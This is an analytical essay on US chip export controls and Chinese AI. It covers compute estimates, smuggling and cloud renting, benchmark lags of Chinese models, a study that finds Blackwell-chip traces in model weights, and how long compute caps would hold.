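China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen two days later but did not resolve their dispute over chips, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). On 30 November, Beijing announced export controls on certain advanced robots, citing national security. The ministry criticised the remote-access rule again the next day, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

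China has suspended a measure that could affect chipmaking more directly. In 2024 it banned exports to the US of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors, and many observers saw the ban as retaliation for chip controls. The suspension now runs until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The wider trade truce ends on 10 January. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to the German market report *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), so the terms of the chip controls could soon change again.

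### Counting China's chips

No government or company publishes a total for China's AI compute. ChinaTalk built one up from four sources.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chips of Chinese design | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
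| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, they are unlikely to all go in the same direction, so the true 90% range is narrower. But the errors may not be independent, and the estimates for smuggling and renting depend heavily on guesswork.

Smuggling is hard to measure because researchers can study only the cases that investigators or journalists have found. ChinaTalk first estimated that 240,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025, then raised its estimate to 312,000 after news of a single scheme to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia hardware to China. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 were smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade statistics also suggest a large flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from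 Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

The amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is even less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post from May 2026, puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper limit assumes that Chinese companies rent nearly everything that US laboratories do not. They would then use about half of the world's AI compute, which is hard to believe. Cloud companies have the figures that could settle the question but do not publish them.

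Two other estimates support ChinaTalk's total. The day after its first article, ChinaTalk published a second that estimated how much compute China would need to train its models and serve their users. It also arrived at 2.8 million, although its author relied on even more guesswork and warned that both articles could be wrong by the same amount. A reader of the first article cited a Chinese government speech giving the country's AI compute as 1.59 million petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second) at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit numbers, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside the country.

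Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where chips ended up. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the US and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad as Chinese would narrow the ratio to about five to one.

American compute is also more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google alone owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. That is nearly twice the 2.8 million that all Chinese companies can use. China's total is only about 1.6 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and every Chinese laboratory, internet company and university has to share it.

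An H100-equivalent in China is probably less useful than an H100 in the United States. More than three-quarters of the computing power in Chinese-designed chips comes from Huawei, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear whether those chips deliver their advertised speed. Nvidia does not repair smuggled chips, so large clusters of them are harder to keep running.

ChinaTalk also thinks that rented chips are of little use for large training runs because they are too far from China. A reader disagreed and seems to be right, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with one another but not with the developer, who can be on another continent. The reader thought that China's rules against sending its users' data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle. One clear advantage of rented chips is that many are of the newest types, which Chinese companies cannot legally buy.

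Without smuggling chips or renting them abroad, Chinese companies would have had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, less than half of what they had. These two routes therefore made the controls about half as strict in practice. Renting provided more computing power than smuggling, and the November rule could make the shortage considerably worse if BIS enforces it and grants few licences.

### Moving compute and reducing it

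Chips that Nvidia is banned from selling to China can still go to other buyers. Suppose the world's factories can make a million chips a year, and at the current price American buyers want 1.2 million and Chinese buyers want 600,000. The chipmaker rations the chips in proportion to demand, so a third go to China. If the US government then bans sales to China, American buyers take the whole million. The ban moves about 333,000 chips from China to the US but doesn't change the world's total.

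If American buyers wanted only 800,000 chips, however, the factories would have 200,000 left over, and the chipmaker would make fewer unless it cut its price or found other customers. Export controls reduce the world's compute only if buyers elsewhere do not want the chips that China cannot buy.

For most of the past few years, buyers elsewhere have wanted the chips that US export controls kept from China. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter was 110% higher than a year earlier, although it sold little to China. In December 2025, H200s were scarce because Nvidia preferred to make newer chips, which it could not sell to China. The US government also assumes that Chinese and American buyers compete for the same factory capacity, since it allows H200 exports only if they do not reduce the supply to American customers.

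Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, so we can calculate how much the controls have moved only by assuming what share of the world's total they would have had. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI put that total at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which Chinese companies can use 2.8 million. The last two columns use the delay formula for taxes, with compute growing 5x a year, and assume that the world's total stays the same and that everyone loses or gains compute in proportion.

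| China's share without controls (assumed) | H100-equivalents moved | Time Chinese developers lose | Time everyone else gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 million | 2.7 months | 2 weeks |
| 30% | 3.2 million | 5.7 months | 7 weeks |
| 40% | 5.2 million | 7.8 months | 2.7 months |

If compute grew only as fast as worldwide chip sales, 2.5x a year, all these times would be about three-quarters longer. They also exclude any effect on software, and they are based on the whole gap, although Beijing's own restrictions, rather than US controls, caused part of it.

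Companies outside China gain less time than Chinese companies lose, because the same chips are a small addition to a large stock. Both effects help keep China behind the United States, but the controls work slightly against the aim of slowing AI everywhere, because they give more chips to the frontier companies.

The controls could still change the world's total computing power over time. Lower sales give chipmakers less reason to build factories, but this effect is probably small because China provides 2% of Nvidia's revenue and other customers are waiting. Controls also encourage China to make more of its own chips, which adds to the total. This addition is small for now, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

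The H200s in Hong Kong are an exception. While they sit in storage, neither Chinese nor American companies can use them, which reduces the amount of compute in use worldwide. If there are 600,000 of them, they are about 3% of the 20 million.

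## Whether export controls have slowed Chinese AI

The controls could slow Chinese AI in four ways. Chinese models could fall further behind the best American ones, companies could release fewer models or release them later, their methods could improve more slowly, or they could have too few chips to serve their users. One can happen without the others. For example, a company that gives its best chips to its researchers may keep up with the best models but still have to turn customers away. In 2026, Chinese models were about four to eight months behind and some of their developers complained of chip shortages, but nobody has measured how much of the lag the controls caused.

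### How far behind Chinese models are

A lag is the time between an American model's release and that of the first Chinese model to match it. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests, and compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. The UK's AI Security Institute studied the same model and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

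| Who measured, and when | Models compared with the US or closed frontier | Lag | Earlier lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months | 3 months in 2025 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | not given |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months | 6–10 months for most of 2025 |

Measurements of the gap differ in trend as well as size. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag has grown slightly, and the British estimate has shrunk. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it holding steady.

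Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the best Chinese model in its May data, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, was open. It scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first American model to score at least that high, five months earlier. The scores are imprecise, though, and the range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, includes the scores of nearly all the models American companies released during those five months.

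CAISI estimates each model's ability and each test question's difficulty together. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting ability scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 has more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI puts V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked as good as American models released only two months before it.

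| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | natural sciences | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | software engineering | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (not public) | rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | cybersecurity | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |

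DeepSeek comes close on well-known public tests but falls far short on the two tests that developers could not easily have prepared for. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds the same pattern more widely and concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some public tests have also become too easy to separate the best models. When they all score above 95% in mathematics, a large difference in ability may produce only a small difference in scores.

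A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much more capable the leader is. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, matching an American model only 3.4 months older. But the best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. If progress speeds up, a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows.

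Other errors make Chinese models look worse than they are. Researchers who want to keep a test private often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek's model on chips it rented itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's own scores. The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda, although CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the results.

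The newest government test covers only cybersecurity. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3, Moonshot's largest model, with leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% on a test of writing attacks on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, while the American models averaged 76.2%. The American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, so the scores reflect the models' ability rather than what ordinary customers can get them to do.

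The blogger Zvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind overall, and at least four. He noted that an unofficial estimate put it exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models in Epoch AI's index. By that measure, Chinese AI had neither slowed sharply nor caught up.

### Releases, methods and capacity

DeepSeek took 484 days to follow V3 with V4, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Week the Race Happened*, though it released its reasoning model R1 and several improved versions of V3 in between. AI Proem's *Part 1* reports talk in Chinese AI circles that DeepSeek held V4 back for almost three months to make it run well on Huawei's chips. If this is true, the shortage of American chips delayed the release of a model that was otherwise ready. Other companies show no such pause. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, K2.5 in January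 2026, K2.6 in April and K3 in July.

It is harder to tell whether Chinese methods have improved more slowly. Moonshot says design changes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into ability, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. The models came out about a year apart, so this gain is close to the 3x a year that analysts often assume for the whole field. But Moonshot is describing its own product, and its figure may leave out gains from better data.

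Training compute gives a rougher check. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out nearly six months later and scored slightly lower, 148 against 150. If software improves 3x a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.7 in six months. If it improves 10x a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 3. Either way, a four- to sevenfold saving remains unexplained. Moonshot may have had better methods than OpenAI or learned from its rivals' models, or Kimi K2.5 may be less capable in general than its test scores suggest. The GPT-5 estimate may also be too high. None of these possibilities suggests that the shortage had stopped Moonshot from finding or copying better methods.

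The shortage shows most clearly in services. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, said in 2025 that it was keeping chips for its own AI work and had too few left to expand its cloud business as fast as it wanted, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue*. Zvi found access to Kimi K3 unreliable in its first days. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) reports that when OpenAI presented its video model Sora in 2024, a Chinese laboratory was developing similar techniques but lacked the compute to make videos longer than a few seconds.

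### What Chinese developers say

After the US restricted remote access to chips in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. He told investors that companies would have less advanced compute no matter when they had begun renting or building abroad, and that Tencent's next models would probably take longer to train. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for overseas data centres.

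Tencent sounded more confident in November 2023, a month after the US tightened its limits on chip speed. Lau said the company had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model because it had been first to order Nvidia's H800. South China Morning Post's *Tencent takes comfort from its huge stockpile of Nvidia chips* reports that he planned to switch to weaker chips for serving users and keep the best ones for training. In August 2025, Tencent said its stock would last for several years of training. But by October 2026 it had arranged to rent 100,000 chips from Oracle, which dropped the deal the next month, according to ServerNews' *Tencent*.

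Companies have reason to play down a shortage to investors, so Lau's warning about late models is more convincing than his earlier assurances, though he might be blaming the shortage for a delay that has other causes. Tencent had the same reason to reassure investors in November, when it also told them that its cloud revenue would hardly suffer, because its efficient models could serve users on a small number of Chinese chips. Not every company is in the same position. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was advertising for engineers to speed up its service on Nvidia chips, although another advertisement suggests that the company is looking at alternatives.

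DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. His own hedge fund funded DeepSeek, so he had less need than Tencent to please investors. But a good model looks more impressive when its developer had few chips, and anyone who hopes the US will relax its controls may complain about them. Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap with American AI may be widening. That is awkward for a company to admit, though it could also help one that wants more support from the Chinese government.

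Claims that China has plenty of chips can be attempts to bargain, as can claims that it has too few. In September 2025, Chinese companies and officials announced a series of advances in domestic chips just before trade talks. Transformer's *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda* argued that China was pretending not to need Nvidia's weaker chips so that the US would offer better ones.

### Small lags and large shortages

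Many critics cite the small lags as proof that the controls have failed. Their argument has three premises:

1. The US meant the controls to slow Chinese AI.
2. Chinese models are only a few months behind.
3. Controls that worked would have left them much further behind.

The second premise is mostly right, even if public tests overstate how good Chinese models are. It also matters more as the models become more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

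The third premise is the weak one, because even a severe shortage should cause only a moderate lag. All US-based users together have about five times as much compute as all Chinese users, counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If both sides have equally good methods and effective compute grows 15x a year, a fivefold disadvantage puts China seven months behind. If software alone improves 10x a year, the lag is five months. A company with a tenth of its rival's compute would be seven to ten months behind. The measured lags of four to eight months roughly match these estimates, so they do not show that the shortage was harmless.

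Defenders of the controls argue that the effect is real but hidden:

1. Chinese companies smuggled chips, rented them abroad and bought stockpiles before each new rule.
2. They saved compute by copying published methods and training on the outputs of American models.
3. Without these escapes, they would be further behind.
4. The controls therefore work, and would work better if the US closed the gaps.

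The first premise has good support. Smuggled and rented chips supplied slightly more than half of Chinese companies' compute by spring 2026, and Tencent's stockpile lasted for years. The second premise concerns training on another model's outputs, which is usually called distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists distillation, industrial espionage and getting more compute as three ways Chinese developers can make up for their lack of chips. Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut the compute needed for a broadly capable model several times over, though probably not tenfold. Distillation doesn't take much text. Developers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

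Chinese companies' reliance on leaked chips, copying and distillation does not prove that export controls slowed them. If leaks helped these companies, stricter controls would have hurt them more, but the actual controls may have had little effect. Chinese companies would also have copied and distilled without any controls, and American companies copy Chinese methods too. Defenders of the controls must also show that Chinese companies would otherwise have had more chips and built better models with them. Chinese buyers have paid far above the usual price for banned or scarce chips, which supports this, since they would hardly do so if clever methods made the chips unnecessary.

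The argument could also be used to explain any result. Its supporters can say that the controls worked if Chinese models are far behind, and that leaks hid the effect if they are close. It can be tested only when someone knows which chips a given model used.

### Traces of banned chips in the models

In a November 2026 study, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, examined the weights, the adjustable numbers inside a model, that Chinese companies had published. He found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China, in six models released since April.

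Before training, a program fills the new model with random-looking numbers calculated from a starting number called a seed. The chip divides this work among its processor units, so the arrangement of the numbers depends on how many units it has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* lists 132 units for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H200, 148 for the Blackwell B series and 152 for the Blackwell GB series. Training changes most of the numbers but leaves some almost unchanged, so DePue could look for the seed and the number of units that reproduce those remaining numbers.

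He tried about 6 trillion combinations, according to the Vietnamese outlet Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. He then repeated the process on real chips for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of weights, 445 of them exactly, but an H100 could not reproduce them. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

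| Company | Models with Blackwell traces |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash, V4-Pro |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro |
| MiniMax | M3 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash |

The traces identify the chips that created the starting numbers, but a company could have moved the model to other chips for training. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes the study as saying the traces support "without proving" the inference that Blackwell chips also did the training. The traces do not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law, since the companies may have rented them abroad. Nobody outside the project has repeated all the tests on real chips, and the researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who are said to have checked the results remain anonymous.

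US officials had made similar claims without publishing evidence. In February, one told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia and would probably remove traces of their use before release, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. In July, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining Blackwell servers and using others in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*.

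DePue estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 each used thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months, though he has little confidence in the numbers. He estimates that some of these clusters cost $200 million to $300 million, which would buy 2,900 to 4,300 chips at about $70,000 each. That is more than ten times as many as a foreign data centre can now offer Chinese customers before its suppliers need a licence.

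The study found traces of Blackwell chips in both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, the models that the American and British governments tested. Their measured lags therefore show how far behind Chinese companies are when they can get some of the best American chips, and may be a poor guide to how those companies would do without them.

Z.ai is the best evidence that a company can manage without Blackwell chips. Its newest models in the study show traces of Hopper chips, as do those of Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun, and the British institute found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only four to seven months behind. But some Hopper chips are banned too, and the method cannot distinguish an H100 from an H800. Few Chinese companies seem to have trained major models without Nvidia chips. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found only one notable laboratory, Z.ai, that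 reported using Huawei's chips among the developers of the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform. Most developers do not disclose their hardware, so others may have used Huawei's chips too. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 entirely on its own chips.

### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

DeepSeek-V3 needed so little compute that many people concluded the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese researchers to become more efficient. We can test this by checking what each of DeepSeek's methods saves. The H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 differed from the banned H100 mainly in their slower connections, so a method developed in response to the controls should reduce the traffic between chips.

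| Method | What it saves | Reason to use it without export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reserving part of each chip for communication, and limiting how many servers handle each piece of text (V3) | traffic between chips | some, but much less with faster connections |
| Mixture of experts (V3 and V4) | operations, since only part of the model works on each piece of text | strong; Google used it years before the controls |
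| Multi-head latent attention (V3) | memory while serving users | strong; every developer pays for memory |
| Arithmetic with shorter numbers (V3 and V4) | time and memory | strong; it also speeds up unrestricted chips |
| Compressed attention for long texts (V4) | operations and memory | strong; long texts are expensive for everyone |
| Adapting the model to Huawei's chips (V4) | the need for Nvidia's chips | almost none |

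Only the first and last rows clearly depend on the controls. DeepSeek's report on V3 says the company set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processor units to manage communication, and sent each piece of text to no more than four servers in any layer that uses experts. This impressive engineering mainly recovered performance that an H100 would have provided without it. Adapting V4 to Huawei's chips probably took time that DeepSeek could otherwise have spent improving the model.

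Scarcity may still have influenced the other methods, because a company with few chips has a strong reason to use them efficiently. Epoch AI thinks such companies may also take more risks, since a failed run costs them less than a leader's much larger run would. But leaders save more money from each improvement. Cutting compute use by a tenth saves $20 million for a company that spends $200 million on compute and $500 million for one that spends $5 billion. Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of chips, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. If scarcity were the main source of efficient methods, more of them should have come from universities and other groups with very little compute.

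Chinese AI companies also share methods. DeepSeek's V4 uses a training algorithm that Moonshot's Kimi models had made popular, according to ModemGuides' *DeepSeek V4 Released*. AI Proem argues that when one Chinese laboratory publishes a solution, the others don't have to use scarce compute to find it again. Scarcity may have helped most by giving Chinese companies a reason to pool their research, although they also publish models for commercial reasons.

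### Chatham House's criticism

The London think tank Chatham House argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. It gives three reasons: smugglers and intermediaries get around the controls, better algorithms increasingly replace computing power, and smaller models are often good enough for countries to benefit from spreading AI through their economies. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong and cheap model despite the controls. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute.

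Efficient methods multiply the value of compute instead of replacing it. If a new algorithm makes every chip three times as useful, a company with ten times as many chips is still ahead, and American companies can use DeepSeek's methods because it publishes them. DeepSeek's V3 and V4 models also don't show what the company could have done under strict controls, because V3 ran on chips that calculated nearly as fast as the banned ones and V4 probably used banned ones. Chatham House itself proposes compute thresholds, which make sense only if compute still matters, along with checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud.

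Smuggling shows that enforcement is poor and that buyers value the chips enough to take legal risks for them. It doesn't prove that hardware has become less important.

Chatham House's argument is stronger if the US wants to keep China from reaching a particular ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon. Hampton makes this distinction between relative and absolute capability. Better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for any fixed ability, so a company with few chips eventually reaches it, even if its American rivals have advanced further by then. The third objection also has some merit, because a model that serves users well on a few Chinese chips can be very valuable to the economy even if it is far behind the frontier.

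### The missing comparison

To know what the controls did, we would have to compare Chinese AI with what it would have been without them. We can't simply compare it before and after the controls, because most Chinese work on models like ChatGPT began after both the controls and ChatGPT itself. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues point out in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the first chip controls came in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. Hampton writes that leading Chinese developers reached the level of GPT-4 by mid-2024, more than a year after OpenAI released it. The lag has since fallen to between four and eight months, but that is no reason to think the controls helped close it. Chinese companies had started late and would probably have caught up somewhat without the controls, perhaps faster.

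The effect of the controls is also hard to separate from the effect of smaller budgets. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI. Removing the controls would not have given those two small companies ten times the budget. Tencent could have afforded more compute. It spent 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) on equipment and other investment in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Beijing also limits H200 imports, which makes the effect of the US controls even harder to isolate.

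Comparing Chinese companies with each other would avoid some of these problems, because they share a government and a market. Kimi K3, with its Blackwell traces, did better than GLM-5.2 on both cybersecurity tests. But Kimi K3 was also newer and, at 2.8 trillion parameters, the largest open-weight model yet, so its lead may have little to do with the type of chip.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 offers a better test of whether export controls slow Chinese AI, because it should hurt companies that rent chips abroad much more than those that own their chips. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, had estimated that remote access would provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If the companies that rent heavily release their next models late and the others do not, a shortage of compute is the likely reason. Researchers would need to know how much compute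 each company had rented, which none of the companies publishes, and to allow several months for training runs already under way to finish.

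## How long a chip restriction keeps working

A restriction that slows AI this year may do little in five years. Better algorithms can get more out of limited compute. Chips can accumulate while a restriction is in force, allowing a sudden jump in AI progress when it ends. Factories beyond the restriction's reach can also make chips.

### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Suppose some dangerous ability takes 10²⁷ FLOP of training today, and a worldwide compute cap limits every model to 10²⁴ FLOP, as the 2025 draft treaty would. The cap is 1,000 times below the need. If better methods divide the need by r each year, developers can reach the ability within the cap after this many years:

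years = ln(1,000) / ln(r)

| How fast the need falls | Years until the cap stops blocking the ability |
|---|---|
| 1.7x a year | 12.6 |
| 3x a year | 6.3 |
| 16x a year | 2.5 |
| 60x a year | 1.7 |

The slowest rate, about 1.7x a year, is 3x halved on a logarithmic scale, which is roughly what Forethought's comparison suggests if training runs cannot grow. Making the cap ten times stricter adds only about two years if the compute needed for a given capability falls 3x a year, and ten months if it falls 16x.

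Cheaper chips weaken a restriction that works through money, such as a tax at a fixed rate, but not this cap, which limits the number of operations. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) estimated that the cost of training a model with a given ability falls about a thousandfold in five years when hardware and algorithms both improve. At its estimated rate of improvement for algorithms alone, the same fall would take about seven years.

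The formula also assumes a steady rate, which would not last if AI systems took over the research and each software advance sped up the next. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that AI could then become extremely powerful very quickly. Suppose the compute needed falls 3x in the first year, 9x in the second and 81x in the third. The thousandfold margin would then last 2.8 years instead of 6.3.

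### Why estimates of the rate differ so much

The 3x figure comes from a study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The 16x and 60x figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The post covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training.

The post combines scores from the Artificial Analysis index with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median of these lines implies that the compute needed to reach a given level falls 16x a year, halving about every three months. A weighted average gives nearly 60x a year, halving about every two months.

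One line implies that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 2x a year, and another implies 30,000x. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which had used a lot of compute for what it could do. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less estimated compute. The method also tends to pick models whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated, because they look the most efficient.

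In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that the result depended on a couple of models that used compute wastefully. The author removed Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and still got 16x for the median and 44x for the average, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections remain. Developers may have trained newer models for the tests in the index, and many of these models reason at length before answering, which reduces the compute needed for training but uses more when the model runs.

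A small model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family used about a tenth of the training compute of a Qwen2.5 model released seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it. But the newer model takes more compute to run because it writes much more text for each answer. In a chip shortage, the extra compute needed to serve users would therefore offset some of the saving in training.

The author expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. The cap in the example would last ten years at 2x and 16 months at 200x. The critic and the author disagreed less than their argument suggests. The critic forecast that matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release would take about 13x less compute, and the author forecast 20x less. Both thought 3x was too low for this kind of progress.

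This kind of progress is catching up, which takes fewer resources than leading. A follower can distil the leader's model, and it knows that the goal is achievable and often roughly how to achieve it. The leader also has to spend resources on approaches that fail. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, with limited public information.

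So the right rate depends on the restriction. Under an export control, the leading companies keep advancing and the restricted ones can follow them, so the catch-up rate applies. Under a worldwide cap that stops everyone short of a new ability, there is no leader to follow, because no model has the ability to distil and nobody knows which method will produce it. The slower rates in the table are a better guide in that case, although researchers can't measure progress at the frontier directly, because they would have to know how well the methods of several years ago would have worked with today's compute.

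In 2024, CNAS expected developers without access to better hardware to be two to three years behind the frontier. Chinese models in 2026 were about four to eight months behind. Fast catch-up may explain part of the difference, but CNAS had assumed controls that worked as well as possible, and Chinese companies got a great many chips that the controls should have blocked.

### What happens when a restriction ends

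A compute overhang is unused capacity that builds up during a restriction and allows a sudden jump in AI ability when the restriction ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets two conditions for such a jump. The restriction must end suddenly, or developers must find a way around it. Developers must then be able to catch up to where they would have been without it. People worry about a jump because it would give safety researchers and governments less time with each new level of ability than steady progress would.

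Whether capacity builds up depends on what the government restricts. Suppose a laboratory's largest run has a size of 1, and the laboratory always gives the same share of its chips to its largest run. In one case, a government bans larger runs for three years, but the laboratory keeps buying chips to serve customers and run small experiments, and its stock grows 2.5x a year, as fast as worldwide chip sales have grown. In the other, governments limit chip production for three years, so new chips only replace worn-out ones.

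| | Ban on larger runs | Limit on chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Just before the restriction ends | 1 | 1 |
| As soon as it ends | 15.6 | 1 |
| One year later | 39 | 2.5 |

The laboratory can start a run nearly 16 times as large the day after the ban ends, but after the production limit ends, it has to wait for factories and data centres, which take years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it. Growth could still be faster than before, because the laboratory may have saved money during the limit and chip designers may have improved their designs.

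A compute tax resembles the production limit because buyers who could not afford chips during the tax do not own them when it ends. For this reason, AI Impacts says the overhang problem does not apply to measures that raise the cost of compute.

Export controls, along with actions by Beijing, have already produced a small overhang. If Chinese companies received all 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong at once, their combined compute would rise by about a fifth, which equals about a month and a half of growth at 5x a year.

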